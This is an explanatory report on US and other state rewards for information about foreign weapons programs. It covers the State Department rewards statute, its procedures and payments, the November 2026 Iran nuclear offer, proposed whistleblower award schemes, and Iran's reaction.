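# State rewards for information on foreign weapons programs

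## What counts as a state reward for foreign information

On 6 November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for useful information on Iran's nuclear program. The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran* reported that the offer covered the program's facilities and equipment, the people who work on it, and any movement of these.

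The offer came from Rewards for Justice, a State Department program that dates from 1984 and has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. Governments pay foreigners for information in other ways too. Some pay them out of a fine, some resettle people who have fled, and some pay a person who is still working inside a foreign ministry or laboratory. These differences determine who can claim, whether informants can count on the money, and how much danger they face at home.

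### Four kinds of payment

A *reward offer* is a state's public promise to pay anyone who supplies a stated kind of information. The information may concern a whole program, as with Iran, or a single person. When the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Kim Se Un, a representative of the North Korean firm Sobaeksu, it mentioned a State Department offer of up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

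A *percentage award* pays an informant a share of the fine that the information produces. The example closest to weapons programs and sanctions is still a draft rule. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, proposed *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026) in April 2026. Under this rule, an informant whose tip led to a penalty of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations* (2026) adds that FinCEN would presume the full 30 percent when the total is $15 million or less. A $10 million penalty would therefore normally bring the informant $3 million, and a $200 million penalty would bring between $20 million and $60 million.

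A *defector payment* goes to an insider who leaves their country for another state and brings knowledge or equipment. An insider is a person whose work gives them non-public knowledge of a program or firm. The payment can be cash, a house, a pension or a new identity.

The last kind is a secret payment to a *recruited agent*, an insider who stays in their position and secretly reports to a foreign intelligence service.

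State rewards for foreign information differ in who may claim them, what triggers payment, whether the offer is public, and whether the informant breaks the law of their own country.

| | Who may claim | What triggers payment | Public? | Breaks the informant's own law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward offer | Almost anyone | A result that the paying state judges useful | The promise is public, the recipient usually secret | Depends on the informant |
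| Percentage award | Anyone who volunteers original information, with some exclusions | A fine above a set size | The rules are public, the informant's name usually secret | Often not |
| Defector payment | An insider whom the host state accepts | Arrival with something the host wants | Rarely | Nearly always |
| Payment to a recruited agent | Only the person the intelligence service picked | Continued secret reporting | No | Nearly always |

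Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026) noted that the State Department gave no specific parameters for what would earn the $20 million. The governing statute, a section of the U.S. Code titled *Department of State rewards program*, allows the Secretary of State to pay "any individual" whose information leads to one of 15 listed results, such as the arrest of a terrorist or the disruption of a terrorist group's finances. Better knowledge of a nuclear program is not on the list. The nearest fit is preventing a terrorist act against Americans or their property, but the link is indirect and relies on the statute's definition of terrorism, which includes acts that substantially help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire one. The Secretary alone decides whether a tip has earned a reward, and no court can review the decision, so an engineer in Iran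 who answers the offer cannot enforce it.

A percentage award is easier to rely on because FinCEN's draft includes an application procedure and a route of appeal, and the informant can work out the possible range once the penalty is known. However, it covers fewer cases because somebody has to pay a fine, and while the Treasury can penalise a bank or trading company that has dealings with the United States, it cannot usefully fine an enrichment plant.

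Reward offers are advertised on social media in several languages, but the payments can be kept confidential. The Secretary can take whatever steps he thinks necessary to hide a recipient's identity, and his report to Congress on each payment, including who received it, can be classified.

That makes it easy to move between the four kinds. Someone who answers the Iran offer over Signal or Telegram begins as a member of the public responding to an advertisement. If the United States relocates him, he becomes a defector. If an intelligence officer asks him to stay at his job and keep writing, he is a recruited agent, whatever he thought he was agreeing to. American law does separate State Department rewards from the Justice Department's own payments to informants, by requiring the two departments to agree on procedures so that one does not duplicate or interfere with the other.

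### Four invented informants

The same person can be both a whistleblower and a spy. A whistleblower reports that somebody has broken a rule to someone who can act on it. A spy gives a foreign state information that their own state keeps secret. Four hypothetical people show how the two combine.

A shipping clerk at a fuel trader in Singapore notices from the delivery papers that one of the company's tankers pumped gasoil into a North Korean ship at sea, and she tells the US government. The transfer breaks *sanctions*, which are restrictions on trade and payments that a state or the United Nations imposes to put pressure on a government, firm or person. UN rules prohibit most trade with North Korea and restrict ship-to-ship transfers, according to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Her employer may also have taken payment through a *front company*, a firm that trades in its own name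 to hide who is behind a deal.

Her case closely resembles a real one. In November 2022, Rewards for Justice advertised $5 million for information on Kwek Kee Seng, a Singapore shipowner. The Maritime Executive's *US Offers $5M Bounty on Singapore Shipowner for North Korean Trade* reported US evidence that a tanker had transferred more than $1.5 million of oil to a North Korean ship in 2019, and charges that Kwek and others had used a series of shell companies to hide their part in such dealings.

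The clerk could try for a reward of the same size. *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers*, from the US government's broadcaster, VOA, describes a standing offer of up to $5 million for information that disrupts the finances of people who support North Korea in certain ways. Because the information must disrupt those finances, she might get nothing for a photograph of one transfer unless the United States could use it to seize a ship or block an account. She might do better with a percentage award if her information led to a company that the Treasury could fine. FinCEN's draft would not require her to have seen the transfer herself, so she could report what a deckhand told her.

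She is purely a whistleblower. As a UN member, Singapore has to apply the UN bans, so she is reporting conduct that her own government forbids. She may have broken a confidentiality clause in her contract, but that is a matter between her and her employer.

An Iranian engineer who assembles centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, sends the Americans the address of a workshop where colleagues have moved a stock of parts. The November 2026 offer clearly covers this information.

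The engineer can arguably be called a whistleblower because his information could help with *verification*, the work of checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Iran has accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. In announcing the reward, the State Department said that Iran's failure to comply had caused the agency to lose its "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stock of centrifuge components. The address he sent could fill part of that gap, but he sent it to a government at war with his own, and the IAEA may never see it. He is both a whistleblower and, in Iran's eyes, a wartime spy, and being seen as a spy could get him killed.

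Iran's *counterintelligence*, meaning a state's work to find and stop spying against it, has the job of catching him. The United States does the same work, and a separate chapter of the U.S. Code, *Rewards for Information Concerning Terrorist Acts and Espionage*, provides for rewards to people who inform on spies. Most large states spend money both on obtaining rivals' secrets and on protecting their own.

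A centrifuge engineer employed by a state program should qualify for a reward. The statute excludes an American or foreign official who supplies the information "while in the performance of his or her official duties", and secretly messaging the State Department is not part of an engineer's duties. An offer that mentions the "scientific community" of a state-run program would also make little sense if the program's employees could not claim. Beth Van Schaack, then the US ambassador for global criminal justice, described a broader exclusion in a related reward scheme for war-crimes fugitives. She told VOA that nobody "working in a formal governmental capacity" could claim, while private people, even the fugitive's family, could. That exclusion would rule out most nuclear engineers.

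**A compliance officer at a chip distributor** checks that customers may lawfully buy advanced AI chips. He finds that several new buyers in different countries share a phone number and that their orders end up in China without a US licence. He has found a *procurement network*, the chain of buyers, brokers, freight agents and front companies through which a state obtains goods that sellers may not supply to it directly. The State Department has sought information on such networks before. USIP's *U.S. Offers Reward for Intel on IRGC* describes an earlier offer on Iran's Revolutionary Guards that covered front companies buying dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. In May 2026, Rewards for Justice (2026) was still offering up to $15 million for information on the Guards' finances.

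The relevant scheme for chips is a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026. It would then go to the House for final passage, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in the House, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of a fine above $1 million, and it expressly includes people who are not US citizens. It would bar awards for information obtained through a compliance role, presumably because catching violations is already the job. The bar would not apply if the informant reported internally and 120 days had passed, or if the informant reasonably believed that the firm was obstructing an investigation or that disclosure was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm. FinCEN's proposal would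 impose a similar 120-day wait on audit and compliance staff, according to the law firm Steptoe in *FinCEN Proposes a Long-Awaited AML and Sanctions Whistleblower Rule* (2026).

Whether the informant is also a spy depends on where he works. In Texas, he is reporting a breach of his own country's law. In Shenzhen, he is giving a foreign government the purchasing records of Chinese customers, perhaps military ones, and since 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered data that bears on national security as well as formal state secrets. The bill treats both cases the same way, because it disqualifies information that the informant obtained by breaking US federal or state criminal law but does not mention foreign law. (Read literally, the 120-day exception lifts even the bar on breaking US law, which may be a drafting mistake.) An informant in Shenzhen could therefore commit a serious crime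 under Chinese law and still qualify as a whistleblower under the bill, which raises a separate question about whether it is legal to induce him.

**A researcher at a foreign state AI laboratory** knows that the laboratory is training a much larger model than her government has admitted. Of the four, she may hold the information that a rival state would most want, and the existing offers fit her worst. None of the 15 results in the State Department statute concerns AI development. The closest is identifying a person who, under a foreign government's direction, helps to break the US law against computer hacking. She could be paid for naming colleagues who broke into an American company's servers to steal a model, but nothing on the list covers the training run.

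The chip bill might cover her if the laboratory's processors were smuggled and the United States fined the seller. It excludes US federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on certain US blacklists, so it would exclude her only if one of those lists named her. FinCEN's scheme would be closed to her, since FindKnowDo describes it as excluding foreign officials and government employees. She could therefore earn millions for an invoice showing where the chips came from, but nothing for information about what the laboratory did with them.

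Her own government would call her a spy in either case, but she is also a whistleblower only if somebody has broken a rule. If a state secretly trains a large model and no agreement forbids it, she has no breach to report and is simply selling the state's secrets. If her government had signed a treaty limiting such training runs, the same message would be evidence of a violation, and she would be in much the same position as the engineer. He could in principle go to inspectors instead of a rival state, but she could do so only if the treaty created a body to receive her report.

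## The US State Department reward program: law, procedure and payments

Congress passed the rewards law in October 1984 to help catch terrorists. It let the Secretary of State pay rewards of up to $500,000 for information that prevented an attack on Americans or their property, or that led to the arrest or conviction of someone who had carried out or plotted one. The department made its Iran offer of November 2026 under the same section of the U.S. Code, which Congress has amended 24 times.

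### What the Secretary may pay for

Congress added the 15 results in today's statute over 40 years and raised the maximum reward along the way.

| Year | Results that Congress added | General maximum per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Arrest or conviction for terrorism, or for plotting it; prevention of an attack | $500,000 |
| 1986 | Arrest or conviction of major foreign drug traffickers | $500,000 |
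| 1989 | None | $2 million |
| 1998 | Arrest or conviction of accomplices (by this year at the latest) | $5 million |
| 2001 | Finding a terrorist leader | $5 million, or more if the Secretary personally judges it necessary against terrorism |
| 2004 | Disruption of a terrorist group's finances | $25 million, with the same exception |
| 2013 | Arrest or conviction for transnational organized crime, or for plotting it; arrest, transfer or conviction of war crimes suspects | $25 million |
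| 2017 | Finding hackers who work for a foreign state; disruption of the finances of certain supporters of North Korea | $25 million |
| 2021 | Finding foreigners who interfere in US elections | $25 million |
| 2022 | Rescue of American hostages, or finding the hostage-takers | $25 million |
| 2024 | Seizure or return of assets that corrupt foreign officials stole | $25 million |

For the first 17 years, the government could pay only after an arrest, a conviction or a thwarted crime. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress extended the program from evidence for trials to intelligence by letting the Secretary pay for the name or location of a terrorist leader, whether or not anyone caught him. The 2017 hacking clause doesn't require a capture either. In July 2021 the State Department used it to offer up to $10 million, as Security Boulevard's *US Offers Bounty for Tips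 on State-Sponsored Cybercrime* (2021) reported.

Every result on the statute's list concerns an offender, an offence or the financing of one. The purpose clause names terrorism, drug trafficking, war crimes, election interference, organized crime and "other related criminal acts". A foreign weapons program, however, may be legal where it operates. Nuclear programs qualify through the definition of terrorism in subsection (k), but no similar definition covers other kinds of weapons program.

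The $20 million Iran offer is below the general maximum of $25 million, so it needed no special finding. The Secretary may exceed that maximum by personally deciding that a larger sum is necessary to fight terrorism. Without that decision, the Secretary may still pay up to $50 million for the capture of a terrorist group's leader. Congress ordered a $50 million reward for Osama bin Laden in 2008 and repealed the order in 2013, after US forces had killed him. Until 2001, funding was the tighter limit, because Congress barred any appropriation that would raise the program's unspent balance above $15 million, less than the Iran offer alone.

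The Secretary needs the Attorney General's agreement before paying a reward in any matter under federal criminal jurisdiction. This protects prosecutions, because a defence lawyer can challenge the credibility of a witness whom the government has paid. Paying for a tip about hackers would normally require that agreement, but paying for one about the layout of an enrichment plant might not.

Because the Secretary's decisions are final, courts have seldom applied the section. The legal database OpenJurist lists only two decisions that do. The leading one, *Guevara v. Republic of Peru* (2006), concerned a reward that Peru had offered for its fugitive spy chief, Vladimiro Montesinos. The appeals court treated the offer as a commercial act, which weakened Peru's claim to sovereign immunity. An informant with a similar claim against the State Department would face subsection (j)'s bar on judicial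 review.

The Secretary can also withdraw an offer. In May 2017 Rewards for Justice offered up to $10 million for information on Abu Mohammad al-Julani, who then led the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda. In December 2024, after the Assad government fell, American diplomats met him in Damascus and the United States dropped the offer. He is now Syria's president, under the name Ahmed al-Sharaa. When the nuclear offer appeared, President Trump was repeatedly saying that Tehran wanted a deal to end the war, according to Al-Monitor. If the two governments reached a deal, the Secretary could cancel the offer without paying informants, such as Iranian engineers, for tips they had already sent.

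### Four programs under one statute

Rewards for Justice is one of four programs that pay under this law. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the State Department's security and law enforcement arm, runs it. The Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs runs the Narcotics Rewards Program and the Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program. The fourth covers war crimes suspects.

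In the narcotics and organized crime programs, an agency proposes a trafficker or crime boss as a target, and an interagency committee must reach consensus on the target and later on the payment, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023). The government pays only if the information leads to that target's arrest or conviction. The narcotics program can legally pay up to $25 million but generally pays no more than $5 million per individual. Rewards for Justice can advertise more broadly, as it did when it sought information on an entire nuclear program, and its committee decides by majority vote.

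The organized crime program may matter for weapons and technology because its list of eligible crimes includes arms trafficking and "U.S. technology transfers". The State Department could probably name the head of a chip-smuggling ring as a target without waiting for the chip bill in Congress. But an informant would not be paid until the smuggler was arrested or convicted, which is unlikely if he stays in a country that wants the chips.

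The programs' payments are also counted separately. The Rewards for Justice total excludes the more than $130 million that the narcotics program had paid to 129 people by January 2019.

### From a tip to a payment

Twenty years ago, an Iranian centrifuge engineer would have had trouble replying safely to an offer like the November one. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of State (2004) described a campaign of posters, matchbox covers and newspaper advertisements. People could send tips through a website, a telephone number, a postal address in Washington or the security officer at the nearest American embassy, but Iran has no American embassy.

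US Central Command, the military command for the Middle East, posts the reward offer on X, and an informant can reply over Signal, Telegram or Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits. Romance Scams Now, a website about online fraud, reposted a State Department notice offering rewards for information on hacking. The notice gave a Tor address for tips and listed cryptocurrency as a possible form of payment, which could let an informant avoid a bank transfer that his government might notice.

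In 2017 Rewards for Justice had six full-time employees. Four of them reviewed incoming information from around the world and dealt with other agencies, according to the *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017) by the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the State Department's internal watchdog.

The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 12* (2003), since revised, contains more detailed rules for checking tips that reach an embassy. One officer, normally the head of security, collects the information and judges whether it is credible and relevant. The officer sends it to Washington through secure channels, with informants' names sent only through a specially restricted channel. Washington usually replies with instructions, such as follow-up questions for the informant.

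The 2003 rules relied on cooperation from the local government. Embassies were to coordinate each stage with the host country's police "whenever appropriate", and the committee that set the reward had to consider the relevant governments' views on paying it. That makes sense for a tip about a bomber hiding in a friendly country, but an engineer informing on Iran's weapons program is hiding from the local authorities. When the State Department offers a reward for information on a rival's weapons program, it therefore cannot rely on local police to check tips, make arrests or protect witnesses.

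An informant cannot apply for a reward. Someone in the US government must nominate him, and almost all nominations come from agencies outside the State Department. In practice, an agency has to receive his tip, use it, see a result and then decide to ask for a reward. If the CIA finds his information valuable but never nominates him, he will probably get nothing and may never learn why. FinCEN's proposed award scheme would let the informant start the process himself.

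**Review.** Program staff first consult the Department's lawyers and a Justice Department representative, who checks that a payment would not disrupt an investigation or trial. The nomination then goes to a committee, which in 2017 had 13 members. The head of the Diplomatic Security Service chaired it, and the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the Treasury had seats. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, did not, although outside officials could advise when necessary. Its absence is unsurprising because Congress's terrorism law created the committee, but it would leave members dependent on advisers when judging evidence such as a drawing of a centrifuge cascade.

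The members vote on whether to recommend a reward and then on the amount. They weigh how serious the danger was, how much the tip helped and what risk the informant and his family ran. Ambassador Van Schaack told VOA that in the war crimes program, the cost of keeping an informant safe also affects the amount.

The committee's recommendation goes to the Secretary of State with the vote tally and any dissents. The Secretary must personally approve any reward above $100,000. The U.S. Department of State's *Delegation of Authority Payment of Rewards* (2018) lets the Assistant Secretary for Diplomatic Security approve smaller ones.

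**Payment.** The money comes from an emergency account known as the K Fund, which is part of the annual foreign affairs spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations* (2026) describes the bill's accounts. The State Department usually transfers the reward to the agency that nominated the informant, and that agency delivers it in exchange for a signed receipt. Since 2004 the law has also allowed rewards in kind, including vehicles. If part of the reward is in cryptocurrency, the Secretary must tell Congress 15 days in advance.

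This procedure limits an informant's secrecy. Van Schaack said that only her program's officers would know a tipster's identity. Under the Rewards for Justice procedure, the nominating agency meets the recipient and collects the signature. The Department must also tell Congress whom it paid, though the 2003 manual allowed an identification number in place of a name.

**Relocation.** The Iran offer mentions only "possible relocation". The 2003 manual described two routes into the United States, the Justice Department's witness protection program and the S visa, a temporary visa for informants. Officials outside the Justice Department could not promise witness protection without its express approval. For an S visa, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General had to agree that the applicant had critical, reliable information about a terrorist organization, enterprise or operation, had shared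 it or would share it with federal investigators or a court, was in danger as a result, and was eligible for a reward.

A nuclear engineer would qualify for that visa only if the government stretched the meaning of terrorism to cover his workplace. He would also have to reach safety first, because neither route would get him out of Iran. The United States has other ways to resettle people it wants, but the reward statute does not entitle an informant to any of them.

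### Can a scientist who works for a foreign state claim?

Subsection (f), which excludes officials acting within their duties, should not stop a centrifuge engineer from claiming a reward, because the phrase about official duties applies to how the employee *furnishes* the information, not how he learned it.

On this reading, a Pakistani police officer who passes a lead to the FBI during a joint investigation gets no reward, because sharing leads is part of the job his government pays him to do. The engineer can claim one even though he learned all his information at work, and even if he writes to the Americans from his desk.

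Subsection (f) contains no words excluding people because they learned the information through their jobs, and the 2003 manual repeats the statute's phrase without widening it. Drafters who want that rule write it explicitly, as in the chip bill's bar on information from a compliance role.

The statute does not bar a scientist employed by a foreign state from receiving a reward. But the Secretary could at any time extend the war crimes program's broader exclusion of government workers to Rewards for Justice, or apply it to a single engineer without announcing it.

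An engineer excluded by subsection (f) would lose both the reward and the chance of an S visa, which requires eligibility for a reward. The only alternative in the 2003 manual was witness protection, which an excluded official could still enter if he had information on terrorism.

### What the program has paid

The government publishes running totals for Rewards for Justice but no list of payments.

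| Date of total | Amount paid since 1984 | People paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Not given | Over 60 | Unknown |
| July 2017 | Over $125 million | Over 80 | About $1.6 million |
| 2021 | Over $200 million | Over 100 | About $2 million |
| November 2026 | Over $250 million | Over 125 | About $2 million |

The 2013 figure comes from findings that Congress attached to the U.S. Code. The 2017 figure comes from the program's website, as cited in the OIG audit, and the 2021 figure comes from the hacking notice.

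These totals are easy to misread because they go out of date. A 2023 report still put the total at over $150 million paid to more than 100 people, less than the Department had already announced in 2021. The November 2026 total also seems to be old, since the same figures were in use in 2022. Either the program has paid very little since then, or the Department has not updated its standard sentence. The Department kept issuing new multimillion-dollar offers during those four years.

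An average of $2 million is a poor guide to what an informant would get, partly because one very large payment raises it. In 2003 the United States offered $15 million for each of Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay. US forces found and killed them less than three weeks later, and one person received $30 million, according to VOA. Without that payment, the average based on the 2017 total falls from $1.6 million to $1.2 million. The average was also about $1.2 million in the OIG's sample of 19 payments between fiscal years 2013 and 2015, which totaled nearly $22.7 million. Most offers at the time were for up to $5 million.

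Payments also seem to have grown. Comparing the 2017 and 2026 totals, the program paid roughly $125 million to about 45 more people, an average of about $2.8 million each. The published figures are all rounded down, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that half of the money paid since 1984 went out after mid-2017.

The average also excludes everyone who sent a tip and received nothing. An engineer deciding whether to contact the US government needs to know the chance of payment as well as its size, and the government has not published the data needed to estimate that chance.

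The case of Ramzi Yousef, whom a US court convicted of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, is one of the program's best known. Rewards helped bring about his arrest in 1995. The program could then pay at most $2 million, so the government cannot have paid the informant more than that unless it did so after Congress raised the limit in 1998. The Air Transport Association and the Airline Pilots Association also had agreements with the Department to supplement some rewards. VOA also credits the program with the capture of Mir Amal Kansi, who murdered two people and wounded three in 1993. In its 2013 findings, Congress also credited the program with arrests and deaths within Abu Sayyaf, a militant group in the Philippines.

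The Hussein case shows more clearly how far the Secretary can stretch the law. The general maximum in July 2003 was $5 million, so he had to find personally that a $30 million payment was necessary to combat terrorism. The brothers were officials of a government that the United States had just overthrown, and they do not fit easily on a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Department now uses the same latitude to advertise for Iranian nuclear scientists.

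The publicly known successes of these rewards were in finding wanted men. None of those that Congress or VOA named involved a weapons program. There may be secret ones that did, since a government that had paid an Iranian or North Korean scientist would have good reason not to disclose it.

### Reports that never reached Congress

Courts cannot review the Secretary's decisions, but the Secretary must report each payment to Congress's foreign affairs committees within 30 days and submit an annual report on the program's spending. Since 2016, the Secretary has also had to report each reward within 15 days of authorizing it.

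The OIG audit found that for all 19 payments, the committee had recommended the reward, the right official had approved it and the amounts matched. However, the Department never reported 13 of the payments to Congress and reported the other six between 40 and 74 days late. Auditors found no sign that anyone had ever produced the annual report required by law. Program officials believed that quarterly reports on the K Fund satisfied the requirement, but those reports left out salaries and travel.

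The reports seem to have been missing because of bureaucracy more than concealment. Each one needed clearance from four offices within Diplomatic Security and six elsewhere in the Department, and some offices mislaid them. Agencies that had delivered rewards were slow to return the receipts. The Department sent the 13 missing reports after the auditors pointed them out, and it accepted all three of their recommendations. Still, the main outside check on a secret payment program mostly did not work for at least three years, and Congress does not seem to have made the Department send the reports.

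The auditors did not assess whether the tips were worth the money. They checked the State Department's files but not those of the agencies that had used the information, where any evidence of its value would be. They estimated that running the program cost about $2.7 million over the three years, or 12 cents for every dollar of rewards.

### Tips, false tips and the cost of a success

The most quoted praise for the program comes from the State Department, which runs it. In its 2013 findings, Congress repeated the Department's description of the program as among the government's most valuable assets against international terrorism. Congress also relied on the Department for the claim that over 60 paid informants prevented attacks or helped to convict attackers.

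The Department does not publish the number of tips it receives, which is where a proper assessment would begin. The hunt for al-Qaeda's leaders suggests that a large number of tips can produce few useful leads. In 2008 The Washington Post reported that the rewards for bin Laden and his deputy had drawn hundreds of anonymous calls but no reliable leads. Domestic schemes have the same problem. Barb Bergin, who chaired Crime Stoppers USA, a network that pays for anonymous crime tips, told MPR News' *Do cash rewards for crime tips work?* (2019) that bigger rewards in well-publicized cases may bring more calls, but that the calls do not necessarily help solve the case.

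Cost per success is just as hard to establish. The narcotics program reports more than $130 million in rewards and 73 major traffickers brought to justice, or about $1.8 million each. But that is the cost per success only if the police would not have caught any of the 73 without the rewards. Rewards for Justice publishes no count of successes to compare with its $250 million.

False tips would probably be a bigger problem for weapons programs than for fugitives. When a tip leads officers to a fugitive, as one did with Ramzi Yousef, the arrest proves the tip was true before the government pays. This keeps the program from paying for false tips, although officials still have to spend time checking them. A tip that centrifuge parts are in a certain building is harder to confirm, because the parts may have moved by the time anyone looks, or nobody may be able to look at all. The committee would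 then be paying on the basis of an intelligence agency's opinion that the tip was probably right, and that agency would usually be the one that had asked for the reward.

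## Offers for information on nuclear programs, from 1955 to Iran in 2026

The United States offered money for nuclear tips almost 30 years before Congress created the State Department's rewards program. In 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for rewards of up to $500,000 for information about traffic in atomic weapons. He was concerned about smuggling, because the air defences that watched for Soviet bombers could not detect a bomb hidden in a ship's cargo.

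### The Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955

President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act on 15 July 1955. It offered up to $500,000, about $6 million in today's money, for information on atomic weapons or *special nuclear material* (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb). The reward covered only weapons or material that someone had illegally brought into the United States, or made or acquired there.

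An awards board decided who had earned a reward and how much to pay. The heads of the Treasury, the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission sat on the board, and the President had to approve any award of $50,000 or more. The board included nuclear specialists, unlike the Rewards for Justice committee in 2017. A foreign informant could also receive an immigrant visa and permanent residence, a better offer than the temporary S visa. Post offices displayed the text of the law in 1957.

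The Act protected American territory and did not offer rewards for information on weapons programs abroad. A Soviet sailor who knew that a weapon was on its way to New York could have claimed a reward, but an engineer who offered the layout of a Soviet plutonium plant could not, because the Soviet Union broke no American law by making plutonium at home.

No payment under the Act is publicly known. This is little evidence of whether the law worked, since nobody is known to have smuggled an atomic weapon into the country either. The law may have deterred someone, or there may have been nothing to report.

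### The 1994 definition of terrorism

Congress added foreign nuclear programs to the State Department's rewards law on 30 April 1994, three years after inspectors in Iraq began to uncover a large secret weapons effort. The amendment was part of the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act, which mostly dealt with sanctions. The amendment widened the meaning of "act of international terrorism" rather than adding a new result to the list of those the Secretary of State may pay for.

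The U.S. Code defines the term to include any act "substantially contributing to the acquisition of unsafeguarded special nuclear material" or of a nuclear explosive device by a person, a group or a non-nuclear-weapon state. Material is unsafeguarded if a state holds it outside the IAEA's inspection system or in breach of it. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the definition covers Iran and North Korea but not Russia or China. An offer for information on China's arsenal would need some other legal basis.

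It is doubtful that this definition can support a reward on its own. Suppose a broker in Dubai ships carbon fibre to Iran for centrifuge rotors, and a clerk in his office reports him. If the fibre contributes substantially to Iran's acquiring unsafeguarded uranium, the shipment is an act of international terrorism. But the first paragraph of the rewards list pays for the arrest or conviction of someone who committed such an act "against a United States person or United States property", and it is hard to identify any such person or property that the broker acted against. The second paragraph, on plots and attempts, contains the same words. The fifth, on prevention, covers only acts that other paragraphs describe, so the same condition applies.

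A looser reading is reasonable because lawyers usually assume that Congress meant an amendment to do something, and the 1994 change might seem to do nothing if helping a foreign bomb program never counted as an act against Americans. But the amendment would still have an effect under a strict reading. It would cover a group that bought stolen plutonium for an attack on an American base, well before the attack took place, and probably also the theft of enriched uranium from an American company. These cases are much narrower than an entire national program.

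Because the United States and Iran have been fighting since February 2026, officials could also argue that any Iranian bomb would threaten American troops and that hindering its construction prevents an attack on them. That argument might work for information about a warhead, but it is weaker for a count of centrifuge parts, one of the things the State Department says the world has lost track of.

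Two other paragraphs avoid the problem because they do not mention acts against Americans. One covers rewards for identifying or locating the leader of a terrorist organization, and the other covers rewards for disrupting such an organization's finances. In March 2025 the State Department closely followed the second when it offered up to $15 million for information that helped to disrupt the finances of the Revolutionary Guards, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization. In the notice, reproduced by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, the department also accused Chinese nationals of helping the Guards to obtain American parts for weapons. Someone who exposed the bank account behind those purchases would clearly have qualified, but someone who knew where Iran kept its uranium would not have, unless he also knew who was paying for it.

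A court is unlikely to settle the question, because the Secretary's decisions on rewards are final. The legal weakness matters more to the informant, since a Secretary who wanted to refuse payment for a nuclear tip could credibly cite the words "against a United States person". A Secretary who paid would have to specify in his report to Congress the acts that the reward concerned, which would mean deciding what the act was when the tip was an address or an inventory.

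### The offer of 6 November 2026

US Central Command, which was fighting the war, helped announce the offer of up to $20 million and possible relocation for information on the Iranian nuclear program's sites, equipment, scientists and their movements. The Jerusalem Post reported that the rewards program decides on relocation case by case and may include the informant's family.

The State Department gave reasons for the offer but no criteria for earning it. It said that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, a short technical step from the 90 percent that a weapon requires, and that no other non-nuclear-weapon state had done so. An engineer with a photograph of a tunnel could not tell from this whether it was worth $20,000 or $20 million. Neither AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) nor The Jerusalem Post identified which paragraph of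 the statute the department was relying on.

The Jerusalem Post found it unclear why the United States had waited until eight months into the war to make the offer. President Trump made the timing odder that week by repeating that US forces had effectively destroyed Iran's nuclear program while also saying that he still had to "take care" of one or two targets. One was Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment site. Tehran denies that the complex is a nuclear facility. The most likely explanation is that the bombing left the United States unsure what had survived and where it was.

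Since the 12-day war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, Iran has refused the IAEA access to the damaged facilities. In early 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the agency reported that it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. A second round of US and Israeli strikes began on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By November, Qatar and Pakistan were trying to negotiate an end to the war.

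### Tehran's reaction

Iran first responded publicly within two days, in *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), a report on Press TV, its state broadcaster's English channel. On 10 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the UN Secretary-General, the president of the Security Council and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. He asked them to condemn the offer, which he called "repugnant", as AFP reported in *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026).

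In the letter, Araghchi argued that the offer would encourage espionage, turn scientists and technicians into targets and violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *伊朗外长致信联合国要求谴责美国悬赏征集伊核情报* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He also said that a public bounty for information on sites under IAEA safeguards would cast doubt on those safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026), he wanted Grossi to protect the information inspectors had collected and to put the matter before the agency's Board of Governors.

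The complaint about scientists has some merit. Israel killed at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists in the June 2025 war, and the American offer asked for information on the program's personnel and their movements, which would include a colleague's name and daily route. The United States may want such details to recruit or question people, but an Iranian physicist has no way to know that.

The complaint about inspections is partly an excuse. Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than 16 months before the offer appeared, so the offer cannot have caused the refusal. It did give Tehran a new argument, which Tehran soon used. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. According to that report, Iran had cited the reward in a letter to the agency and stressed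 that nobody should disclose or exploit information on its program. The main reason Iran gave for refusing to discuss inspections was still Trump's threats of further attacks.

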